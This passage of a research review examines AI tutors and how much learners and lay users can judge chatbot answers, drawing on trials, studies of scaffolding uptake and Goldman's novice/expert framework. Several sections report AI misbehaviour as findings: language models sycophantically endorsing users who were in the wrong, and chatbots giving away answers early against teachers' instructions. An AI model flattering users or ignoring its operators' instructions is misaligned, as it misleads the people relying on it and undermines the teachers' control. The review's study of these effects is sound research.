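These percentages also depend heavily on a few chatbots. The five busiest accounted for 56% of the conversations, and one seems to have produced about four fifths of the cases where the chatbot gave the answer too early. Only eight of the 35 chatbots were mainly meant to help people learn. The others gave information, such as answers about a course, or helped with tasks. The table covers chatbots that teachers built for various purposes, so its percentages may not hold for those built as tutors.

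GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged most of the conversations. Two of the researchers also judged 45 of these, and the model agreed closely with their joint verdict (0.85 after correcting for chance). But the researchers had used the same 45 conversations to refine the definitions the model applied, so it might agree with them less on new ones.

Liu and colleagues then tried to fix the most common problems by adding general instructions and a reminder of what the teacher wanted. In a test with 200 college students playing the intended users, the average number of these problems per conversation fell from 1.4 to 0.5. The chatbots overloaded students with information or questions much less often, but they still skipped steps in 32% of conversations, compared with 44% without the fix. They also gave away answers too early somewhat more often (9.8%, up from 6.0%), perhaps because they asked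 fewer questions.

The study did not measure learning, and students may still learn something from a chatbot that ignores some of its instructions. But the results are a reason not to expect the gains seen at Harvard from just any chatbot given a teacher's instructions.

### The comparison that is missing

The main trials differ in how much human teaching was still involved when pupils used AI:

| Trial | What the AI group had | What the other group had | Duration |
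|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | AI lesson written by the course's teachers, with no human present | Class with an instructor | One lesson of each kind per student |
| LearnLM and Eedi | AI messages that a human tutor checked | Human tutor alone, by chat | Separate sessions over seven weeks |
| Tutor CoPilot | Human tutor with AI suggestions | Human tutor alone | Two months |
| Robinson and colleagues | AI platform alone | The same platform with a human helper | 14 to 31 weeks |

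None of these trials compared an AI tutor working alone with skilled human teachers over a school year. Kestin and colleagues came closest, but their trial covered only one lesson. Robinson and colleagues followed pupils for much longer, but their helpers weren't there to teach. Combining the two results doesn't provide that comparison, because a tutor that does well for one lesson may not keep a pupil working all year.

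The LearnLM team suggests a better trial, in which each pupil would keep the same kind of tutor for several months and take an outside test at the end. To test AI on its own, the researchers would also have to stop correcting its messages and count the pupils who gave up.

Stanford University's SCALE Initiative lists 166 entries under randomized trials in its collection of studies on AI in education. Among 30 consecutive entries dated April to July 2026, many titles concern narrower questions, such as the timing of AI help or feedback on writing. Only one title mentions a comparison between AI and teachers, and that comparison is about feedback on pupils' writing rather than a course of teaching.

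A longer trial of AI on its own would also test how much harm uncaught errors do, which the existing trials mostly did not. At Harvard, teachers had prepared the lessons, and on Eedi, a tutor read every message before the pupil did, so learners seldom had to catch mistakes themselves. Learners did have to catch them in Li and colleagues' study, with poor results, but that chatbot made mistakes on purpose, so a good AI tutor would probably do less damage in a single lesson. Over a year, though, a few early misunderstandings could affect much of what a pupil learns later, and a human teacher would have more chances to notice them.

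## Do learners know how much they have learned?

A student could catch every mistake an AI tutor makes and still misjudge how much she is learning from it. To know how much the tutor helped, she would have to compare what she can do now with what she could have done after a different lesson, which she never had. Researchers can make this comparison by teaching similar groups of students in different ways, and they did so long before AI tutors existed.

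In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups covered the same content with the same handouts, and the instructor did not try to persuade anyone that either method was better. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less.

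In interviews, some students complained that active learning felt "disjointed", according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. They disliked the frequent switches between group work and the instructor's feedback, and they worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Deslauriers thinks that students at a brilliant lecture, by contrast, feel they are learning but remember little of it an hour later.

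Students don't always underrate active classes. In the randomized trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more in active sessions than in lectures. The researchers suggest that these students may have been better at judging their own learning, since they all had a bachelor's degree and had completed a year of medical school. But students with stronger academic records showed the same pattern as the rest, which doesn't fit that explanation very well.

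Students can also rate two classes similarly even when they learn more in one. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared two versions of a statistics workshop. Some students took part in an experiment and analyzed their own class's data, while others heard about the experiment and analyzed a ready-made dataset. Students in the active version showed more knowledge and confidence, but they didn't rate the workshop more highly. Only 39 students filled in the questionnaire, so the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings.

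### Do students learn more from professors they rate highly?

Nearly all North American universities ask students to rate their professors, and many use the ratings to decide whom to hire and promote. Researchers test these ratings in courses with many sections, each with its own instructor but all with the same final exam. If students learn more from the instructors they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should have higher average exam scores. A 1981 review of 68 such studies found an average correlation of 0.43 and concluded that the ratings were valid.

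*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) argues that small studies inflated this figure. In a study of five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, whereas with 80 sections 0.22 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to have implausibly high correlations. One study of five sections found a correlation of about 0.9, another of the same size found −0.8, and a study of 82 sections found 0.21. When Uttl and colleagues combined all the studies of this kind, they found no significant correlation between ratings and learning.

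Students may still be able to recognize good teaching. Instructors who follow the same syllabus toward the same exam may differ little in how much their students learn, so students would have little difference to notice. Even then, the ratings wouldn't help a university choose the instructors whose students learn more.

### Practicing mathematics with GPT-4

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what students learned with AI and what they believed they had learned. Their trial involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. The paper appeared in PNAS in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design and the students' beliefs in detail.

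Students in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in the practice period:

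- Control classes had their textbooks and notes.
- Other classes also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT's. Its instructions told GPT-4 to tutor the student and follow the student's requests.
- The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Its instructions were to give hints and never the full solution.

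The table adds the researchers' estimate of each tool's effect to the control group's average score.

| | Practice, with any help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students who used GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, and those who used GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

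The estimated loss is 17%, but the true loss could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. A simpler comparison, planned in advance and not adjusted for students' earlier grades, gave a loss of about 11%. The loss was statistically significant in both analyses. A 17% loss is equivalent to about 0.2 SD, similar to what pupils gain from a large human tutoring program. But an exam right after one practice session is a much narrower test than those programs use, and it can't show what students remembered months later.

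Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT Base harmed students by giving them false answers, although it was right only 51% of the time when they asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. They checked whether students did especially badly on exam problems that resembled the practice problems GPT Base usually got wrong.

The researchers think students mostly copied the answers. GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its errors in method, although students who were following the solution should have caught arithmetic errors more often. The most common first message to GPT Base, at 31%, was some version of "what is the answer?" Students using GPT Tutor learned to ask for help or attempt an answer, and by the last session they most often started with an attempt.

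If copying was the cause, a more accurate model would not solve the problem. Students would copy more right answers and get higher practice scores, but they would still skip the work. The practice counted toward their grades, which gave them a reason to copy, and some may have known that they weren't learning much.

### What the students believed

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students who had used GPT Base gave themselves about the same ratings as the control group, although they scored lower on the exam. GPT Tutor users rated their performance higher than the control group rated its own, although they scored no higher. They also found the practice session more useful.

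Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were too optimistic, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks for the GPT Base group. Across the trial, students with better earlier grades did better on the exam and also thought they had done better. If the GPT Base students had sensed their loss equally well, their average rating of their exam performance would have fallen by about 0.10 on the researchers' statistical scale (calculated here from the published results). The estimated fall was 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.15, so a fall of 0.10 is quite possible.

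Students' answers may also have missed the loss because the options included "average" and "above average", which could have led them to compare themselves with their classmates. Everyone in a class had used the same tool and missed the same kind of practice, so a student who made that comparison would have had no reason to think she had done badly.

The result for GPT Tutor is harder to explain this way. If students in that group had rated themselves against their classmates, their ratings should have matched the control group's. Instead they were significantly higher, though the difference was small (0.13 on the same scale).

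The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the AI's help. GPT Base users offered about two minutes more than the control group, and GPT Tutor users offered nearly four more. The AI would have helped them answer the exam questions, so it made sense to give up a few minutes for it, and their offers are weak evidence of how much they thought they had learned.

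### Why ease feels like learning

People can't observe their own learning directly, so they judge it by signs such as how easily they followed an explanation and how many problems they got right. These signs are more useful when students work without much help. In the Turkish control group, the average practice score was within four percentage points of the exam score. The practice score was 15 points higher than the exam score with GPT Base and 33 points higher with GPT Tutor.

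Students who judged their learning by how well practice went would therefore have been most overconfident with GPT Tutor, which fits the survey results. The students took the survey after the exam, so any such overconfidence remained after half an hour of working on similar problems alone.

Even without AI, a lecture can make students think they have learned more than they have. The instructor solves a problem smoothly, every step makes sense, and the student assumes she could now do it too. In an active class she has to try it herself and may get stuck in front of her classmates. Getting stuck feels like failure, even though the attempt may be what helps her learn the method. Psychologists call such obstacles "desirable difficulties".

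Deslauriers and McCarty, in TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, advise teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning. This could make students more patient with good teaching, but students also struggle when an explanation is bad. The learners in Li's study got more statistics problems wrong because their chatbot had told them false things, and telling them that the difficulty was good for them would not have helped.

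Experience can partly correct these impressions. Students can discover the value of active classes over a semester, but may learn less in the first weeks if the classes put them off, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*. Someone who studies at home with a chatbot may not have to work without it until the final exam, when it is too late to study differently.

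### How students get around hints

If answers feel like progress and hints feel like an obstacle, students will tend to ask for answers. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) reports that in university programming courses and follow-up experiments, students who discussed the topic with a language model and asked for explanations benefited, while those who relied on it heavily to solve their exercises learned less. People who had never used a language model before were especially likely to rely on it this way. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports similar concerns about students skipping the mental work in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed.

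Scaffolding is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if students go along with the hints. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined how often they do. They report analyzing 9,490 chats from nine collections, although their counts for each collection add up to 9,098. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave every chat two scores. The first, from 1 to 5, measured how much the tutor used hints and guiding questions. The second, uptake, ran from +1 if the student followed the tutor's lead to −1 if the student ignored it and steered the chat elsewhere.

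| Collection | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors teaching schoolchildren mathematics | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| Khan Academy's AI tutor, selected good examples | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| AI tutor for English writing at university | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| AI tutor on a university science and engineering platform | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| General chatbot for programming coursework | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| Chatbot for university mathematics materials | 1.41 | −0.07 |

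The table leaves out three collections that researchers built to develop or test AI tutors, in which AI played at least some of the students. Uptake in these collections averaged 0.59 to 0.80, so their students were much more cooperative than most real students who used chatbots. A tutor that does well with such cooperative students may do worse with people who just want the answer.

The human tutors and the AI tutor on the science and engineering platform used about the same amount of scaffolding, but the human tutors' pupils followed it much more. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students can ignore a chatbot without seeming rude or embarrassing themselves. That is plausible, but the human tutors' pupils were also younger than the university students who used the AI tutor. The human tutors opened the conversation with a set question, whereas the university students started the chat themselves.

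An AI tutor may also reveal the answer if a student insists, as one did after a series of hints in a chat on the science and engineering platform. GPT Tutor had instructions never to give a full solution, and the Turkish students used it in a classroom where adults kept them off other websites. At home, a student who finds a tutor too strict can open another chatbot.

### Is ignoring the hints always bad?

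Neagu and colleagues distinguish students who ask for just enough help to continue from students who hand over the whole task. A guiding question may help a student who has just got stuck, but a student who has worked on the problem for hours may need a direct answer.

Some of the low scores support them. In one chat, the tutor asked a student to write down the quadratic formula, and the student got an uptake score of −0.5 for asking whether another method would work. In another, a chatbot gave a full solution and the student replied with their own working, perhaps to check it. That reply got the lowest possible score, −1. Neither student was avoiding work. Neagu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the chat alone whether a student is taking charge of their learning or avoiding it.

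The scores are also somewhat rough. Two people reviewed 282 of the chats and agreed with 79% of GPT-5-mini's scores on average, but they had seen the scores first, which may have made them more likely to agree. The researchers didn't measure learning either, so they can't say how often ignoring hints did harm.

Whether students should be free to skip the hints depends partly on how well they know what they need. They have some evidence that a direct answer would help only once they have tried the problem and found the step they can't do. The Turkish students with GPT Base often asked for the answer straight away, and their exam results suggest that this didn't serve them well, whether they misjudged what they needed or only wanted the practice marks.

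### What ratings can't show

Researchers could compare AI feedback with a teacher's by having learners rate each without knowing who wrote it, then testing what they had learned. Learners who know the source may rate the feedback based on what they think of AI in general. Even blind ratings show only which feedback learners liked, unless a test follows. A limited search in October 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 that used both blind ratings and a test.

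In the Tutor CoPilot trial, pupils dealt only with a human tutor, whether or not the tutor had AI suggestions. The suggestions improved pupils' test results but barely changed the ratings they gave. In the Harvard physics trial, by contrast, students learned more from the AI tutor and also felt more engaged.

Satisfaction therefore doesn't show whether students have learned. A college that went by how much students felt they had learned would have chosen the lectures over the active physics classes. But students don't always dislike the lessons that teach them best, since the Harvard students and the medical students liked the active or AI lessons more.

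Asking teachers instead may not solve the problem. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the Turkish trial's researchers work, reports that teachers seemed too worried about AI and tended to dismiss its advantages. Students' scores on work done with the AI's help are no better as a guide. A company selling GPT Tutor could truthfully tell a school that students found their practice more useful and scored 127% higher while using it, but the school would still not know that those students did no better on the exam.

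## Why do people accept wrong answers?

People tend to check an answer only when something makes them doubt it. Some of the learners in Li's study doubted an answer when it conflicted with what they already knew. Beginners know little about a subject, so a wrong answer is less likely to conflict with what they know.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how far people's existing beliefs protect them from wrong advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model told to argue for one of the options, and could change their answer after each discussion.

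Advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth than for a falsehood, but only if the participant had started out very confident. With other participants, they were about equally persuasive either way. Participants who reported on a questionnaire that they enjoy effortful thinking were the best at resisting persuasion.

The researchers couldn't assign confidence at random, so people may have felt sure about questions where the truth was also easier to defend. Confidence also isn't the same as knowledge, since the students in the trial run were 64% confident on average. But people who feel sure of an answer probably know something about the topic, which they can use to test what the adviser tells them.

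A chatbot's fluency may also remove a reason to check its answers. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), people normally start to monitor their thinking when something feels difficult, but instant, fluent answers reduce that feeling, especially for novices. A student who gets stuck in her own calculation knows to look for a mistake, but she doesn't get stuck when she reads a chatbot's calculation, even if it contains the same mistake.

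### Longer answers and surer wording

People who can't judge what an answer claims may go by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this by comparing users' confidence in a language model's answers with the internal probability the model gives each possible answer. Researchers can read these probabilities, but users normally don't see them.

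In the first experiment, 122 people saw a language model's answers, each with the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The table shows the chance that a randomly picked right answer got a higher probability than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
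| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia questions | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If confidence follows a bell curve, 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, even lower than the 0.5 for readers of medical answers in Shekar's main experiment. The models' own confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right, but the explanations didn't convey it. When the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers described this to UC Irvine (2025) as a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know."

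Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This finding is less informative, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its exam questions right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too confident in the study, but perhaps not in everyday use. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

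In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations that 179 other people saw. Some were long, some were short, and some contained only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The phrase could also be "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of how confident the model really was.

People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. Different people saw the same answers with explanations of different lengths, so the extra trust in answers with longer explanations must have come from the explanations rather than the answers. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the scale used in the table, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

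Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. People were better at telling which answers were right in those cases, but their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

All three models are old, but newer work also suggests that explanations can make errors harder to catch. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who got a language model's explanation of an AI answer with people who had only a PDF to check the answer against. Those who got the explanation trusted the AI more and were worse at detecting errors. People who got a tool that only found relevant content relied on the AI less. Conversation may add to the effect. Jones and colleagues found that discussing a question with a model was much more persuasive than reading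 a one-line hint that named the answer.

Agreement between sources can also mislead people. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI system that drew on several kinds of data and showed users whether these pointed to the same conclusion. People relied on the system more when the data agreed, although agreement did not indicate whether the system was correct. People who compare several chatbots' answers to a legal question could be misled in the same way.

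### Misjudging one's own performance

Someone who thinks a task went well has little reason to check it for errors. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), participants answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They had to send it at least one message per question. Afterwards, they estimated how many questions they had got right.

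A second study added a group without AI and promised participants extra pay for accurate estimates.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In Study 2, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people with AI, although the university's announcement of the published paper is titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Fernandes and colleagues found more overestimation with AI when they used a statistical model to compare Study 1 with an earlier sample that had no AI. But the people in that sample took part in a different study and had no reward for accuracy, so the comparison within Study 2 is more convincing.

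Participants may also have misjudged ChatGPT more than themselves. In Study 1, they thought ChatGPT would have got 17.7 questions right on its own, but it averaged 13.7. If they believed that and mostly copied its answers, their estimate of 16.5 for their own score did not show much overconfidence in themselves. About 59% of them described relying heavily on the AI, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21).

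In an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that participants underestimated rather than overestimated their scores on a final test of six questions. Those who had used AI without any further support underestimated their scores by 0.53 points on average, and those who hadn't used AI by 0.93, a difference that could be due to chance. So people often misjudge their own performance, but it isn't clear that AI makes this worse.

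People's confidence in individual answers matters more for catching errors, because they could use it to decide which ones to check. In Fernandes's first study, participants' confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, and a five-point gap is hard to use for that purpose. Neither paper tested whether people who overrated themselves were also more likely to accept a wrong answer, so overconfidence has less support as an explanation than wording and length do.

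### Answers that take the user's side

Users may also accept a wrong answer because it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases on average.

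The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or sided with the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

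| Effect of the sycophantic replies | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A warm, humanlike tone did not significantly change how much the replies swayed them, nor did telling them the reply came from an AI or from a person. The replies swayed participants more if they considered the adviser objective. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to fix a behavior that users like.

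These experiments help answer whether people are swayed when the conflict is their own, which Chi's study left open because its participants read about other people's troubles. People discussing their own conflicts were clearly swayed, though less than people imagining a conflict. This difference doesn't show that personal involvement protects people, because those with a real conflict had probably thought about it for some time, while the others had only just read about theirs.

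Nobody knew who was in the right in the live chats, so that experiment shows that agreement influences people, but not that it leads them into error. People may also have rated agreeing replies higher without being swayed by flattery, since someone who sincerely believes she did nothing wrong should think a reply that agrees with her is more accurate. But participants also became surer that they were right after a single exchange with a model that had heard only their side.

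Part of the reason may be what the replies left out. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the researchers report that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If a user had overlooked the friend's side of the story, a reply that also left it out would not remind her of it.

Flattery may help persuade people on factual questions too. In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, it was the strategy most closely associated with success. But the advisers chose when to flatter, so they may have done it more when the other person was already starting to agree.

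### When it pays to accept everything

Accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. Hardwig argued that a layman can rationally rely on an expert he can't check, and it may also be rational to rely on an AI that is right more often than its user.

The hypothetical user from earlier catches 40% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. We now also assume that after rejecting the AI's answer, this user works out the answer alone and is right half the time. The table compares this approach with accepting every answer.

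| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Correct after accepting everything | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 94% |
| 5% | 95% | 91% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 65% |

If the AI gets 5% of 1,000 answers wrong, the user rejects 20 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones. Answering those questions alone, the user corrects 10 of the AI's errors but gets about 48 questions wrong that the AI had right. Rejecting answers this way improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 20% of the time.

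In general, let e be the AI's error rate, c the user's catch rate, f the false-alarm rate and a the chance of being right alone. Rejecting a wrong answer helps if the user then gets it right, and rejecting a right answer hurts if the user then gets it wrong. So filtering pays if

a × c × e > (1 − a) × f × (1 − e),

which puts the break-even error rate at

e = (1 − a)f / (ac + (1 − a)f).

The next table applies this formula to the invented user and to two groups from earlier studies. It assumes that each group's catch and false-alarm rates would stay the same whatever the AI's error rate.

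| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Break-even if right alone 25% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented user | 40% | 10% | 43% | 20% | 3% |
| Shekar's readers of medical answers | 13% | 5% | 54% | 28% | 4% |
| Deutsch and Oca's engineering students | 92% | 21% | 41% | 19% | 2% |

The engineering students were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also rejected more right answers, so their break-even is close to the invented user's. If the AI's error rate is above that point, they would gain much more from filtering than the invented user would. In this table, the break-even depends more on what people can do after rejecting an answer than on how well they judge it.

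Real participants have also done slightly worse by not always accepting the AI's answers. On the exam questions in Steyvers's experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Fernandes's participants scored slightly below ChatGPT's own average in both studies.

Steyvers's participants were somewhat able to tell wrong answers from right ones. The models were wrong on 61% of the answers that people overrode, compared with about half of all answers. When people overrode a wrong answer, they chose the right one about 54% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three remaining options. But overriding a right answer always made them wrong. At these rates, overriding would improve accuracy only if a model were wrong on more than about 55%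 of all its answers.

### Where the case for deferring breaks down

The calculation assumes that people who reject an answer have no other help. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can often check facts quickly against other sources. If checking made the hypothetical user right 90% of the time, filtering would help whenever more than about 3% of answers were wrong. Asking the same model again would help less, since it may repeat its mistake. The formula also leaves out the time that checking takes.

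Counting correct answers treats every mistake as equally bad. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of medicine, following the advice could be dangerous, while rejecting it might only mean waiting an afternoon for a pharmacist to call back. If accepting an AI's error did ten times as much harm as a mistake made alone, the invented user's break-even would fall from 20% to about 1%. But differences in harm can also favor deferring to the AI. If the chatbot rightly tells someone to go to the hospital, ignoring it could be the most harmful mistake. If mistakes of that kind were ten times as bad as any other, the break-even would rise to about 71%.

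Errors also cluster by topic. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers concern a recent change in the law and 40 of them are wrong, while only 10 of the other 900 are. The overall error rate is still 5%, so accepting everything gives 950 correct answers and filtering everything gives about 912. Filtering only the answers about the new law gives 955.

People may accept wrong answers because they are poor at guessing where an AI is weak. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports that we form beliefs about what other people know by generalizing, and that we do the same with language models. For example, if a friend is fussy about grammar, we might expect them to be good at constructing sentences too. But a chatbot that explains the basics of contract law well may still be wrong about a recent amendment, as some were in John and colleagues' test.

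Most users don't know the overall error rate either, so they can't tell whether it is above or below the break-even point. How often they doubt answers is little help, because the hypothetical user would doubt 11.5% of answers if 5% were wrong and 16% if 20% were wrong, a difference that is easy to miss without keeping count.

Experience with an AI doesn't necessarily stop people from accepting its wrong answers. Jones and colleagues gave some participants a model that always argued for the right answer and others a model that always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the model that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. Participants tended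 to start out trusting the model and became warier only when they saw evidence that it was wrong, which someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a lease may never see.

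## What helps a non-expert judge better?

People who seldom find out whether an answer was right need other evidence to judge it. Goldman (2001) lists five kinds that a novice might use when two experts disagree: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and the value of each kind changes when the adviser is a chatbot.

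All five are ways of judging the experts, because Goldman assumes that a novice can't settle the question itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, agrees that trying to settle the question is unpromising, but argues for giving up Goldman's problem rather than solving it. A chatbot user is sometimes better off than Goldman's novice, because they may be able to check part of an answer easily.

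### Judging the adviser

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric. But a novice might notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, and take this as a sign that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since good debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

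A chatbot usually has no opponent to compare it with, and its replies are smooth whether they are right or wrong. Goldman mentions Scott Brewer's point that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, and something similar may be true of chatbots. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* points out that people prefer long, detailed explanations and that developers often train models on people's preferences, which would shape how the models write.

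Third-party appraisals of human experts include degrees and licenses. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a published test score, which may show that a model can answer questions in a field correctly but not that a layperson can get those answers from it. In Bean's medical trial, some models did well on exam questions about conditions that few of their users identified.

A novice can often use evidence about an adviser's interests without knowing the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot earns no fee for recommending an operation, but its developer gains if users come back, and Cheng's experiments found that people preferred models that took their side. A user who has asked a chatbot about a quarrel could test for this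 bias by describing it again from the other person's point of view. If the chatbot now sides with the other person, its first answer was poor evidence of who was right.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can check past answers because a statement that only experts can assess at first ("esoteric") can later become one that anyone can check ("exoteric"). Few people in 2000 could have said whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a certain day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have named the right repair can see that the car now runs, but not, as the economists point out, whether it needed a new engine.

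A user can build a record of a chatbot's accuracy in minutes by asking it questions whose answers are easy to look up. The record has to be fairly long to be informative, because a model that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of getting 20 questions in a row right. The questions also have to be on the topic the user wants advice about, because errors tend to cluster by topic. Developers replace their models often, so an old record may be for a different model.

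### When agreement adds something

Users who ask several chatbots the same question are relying on the agreement of other experts. Goldman uses probability theory to work out when this should make a novice more confident. Suppose that expert X asserts a claim, H. How far this supports H depends on how much likelier X was to assert it if it is true than if it is false. If a second expert, Y, then asserts H too, the odds that H is true are multiplied by

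P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y believes whatever X believes, the probability that Y agrees is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same is true if Y only sometimes agrees with X, as long as Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

A second chatbot's agreement is stronger evidence when the two chatbots make their mistakes independently. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the user has no idea of the answer beforehand. The odds that the first chatbot's answer is right are 9 to 1. If the second chatbot agrees, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or 99%. Now suppose instead that the second chatbot agrees with 95% of the first one's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.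 It is still right about 90% of the time, but its agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.6 (0.95 divided by 0.60), so the first answer is 93% likely to be right.

Models from different companies may share training data, so they could make the same mistakes without copying each other. Goldman makes a similar point about people in the same field, who often draw on a common source. Asking the same model again can be even less useful, because it may repeat its mistake, as GPT-5.1 did in Deutsch and Oca's test.

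Disagreement between chatbots can be more useful than agreement. The two invented chatbots disagree on 8.5% of questions, and the first is wrong on nearly half of those, compared with 10% of all questions. A user who checked only the answers on which they disagreed would catch 40% of the first chatbot's errors and wrongly doubt 5% of its right answers. The user would miss the other 60% of its errors because both chatbots give the same wrong answer.

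### A warning on every answer

Goldman's reasoning also applies to warnings. A warning that comes with every answer is as likely to appear beside a right answer as a wrong one, so it can't help people tell which answers are wrong. It may remind them that the system makes mistakes, but it can only make them more suspicious of all its answers.

Li and colleagues found in an earlier study that learners seldom reported a chatbot's errors. They have since tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Learners who rely on a chatbot less will avoid some of its mistakes, but they may also miss helpful explanations. The researchers suggest making the chatbot's expressions of uncertainty more credible and keeping learners engaged even when they stop using it.

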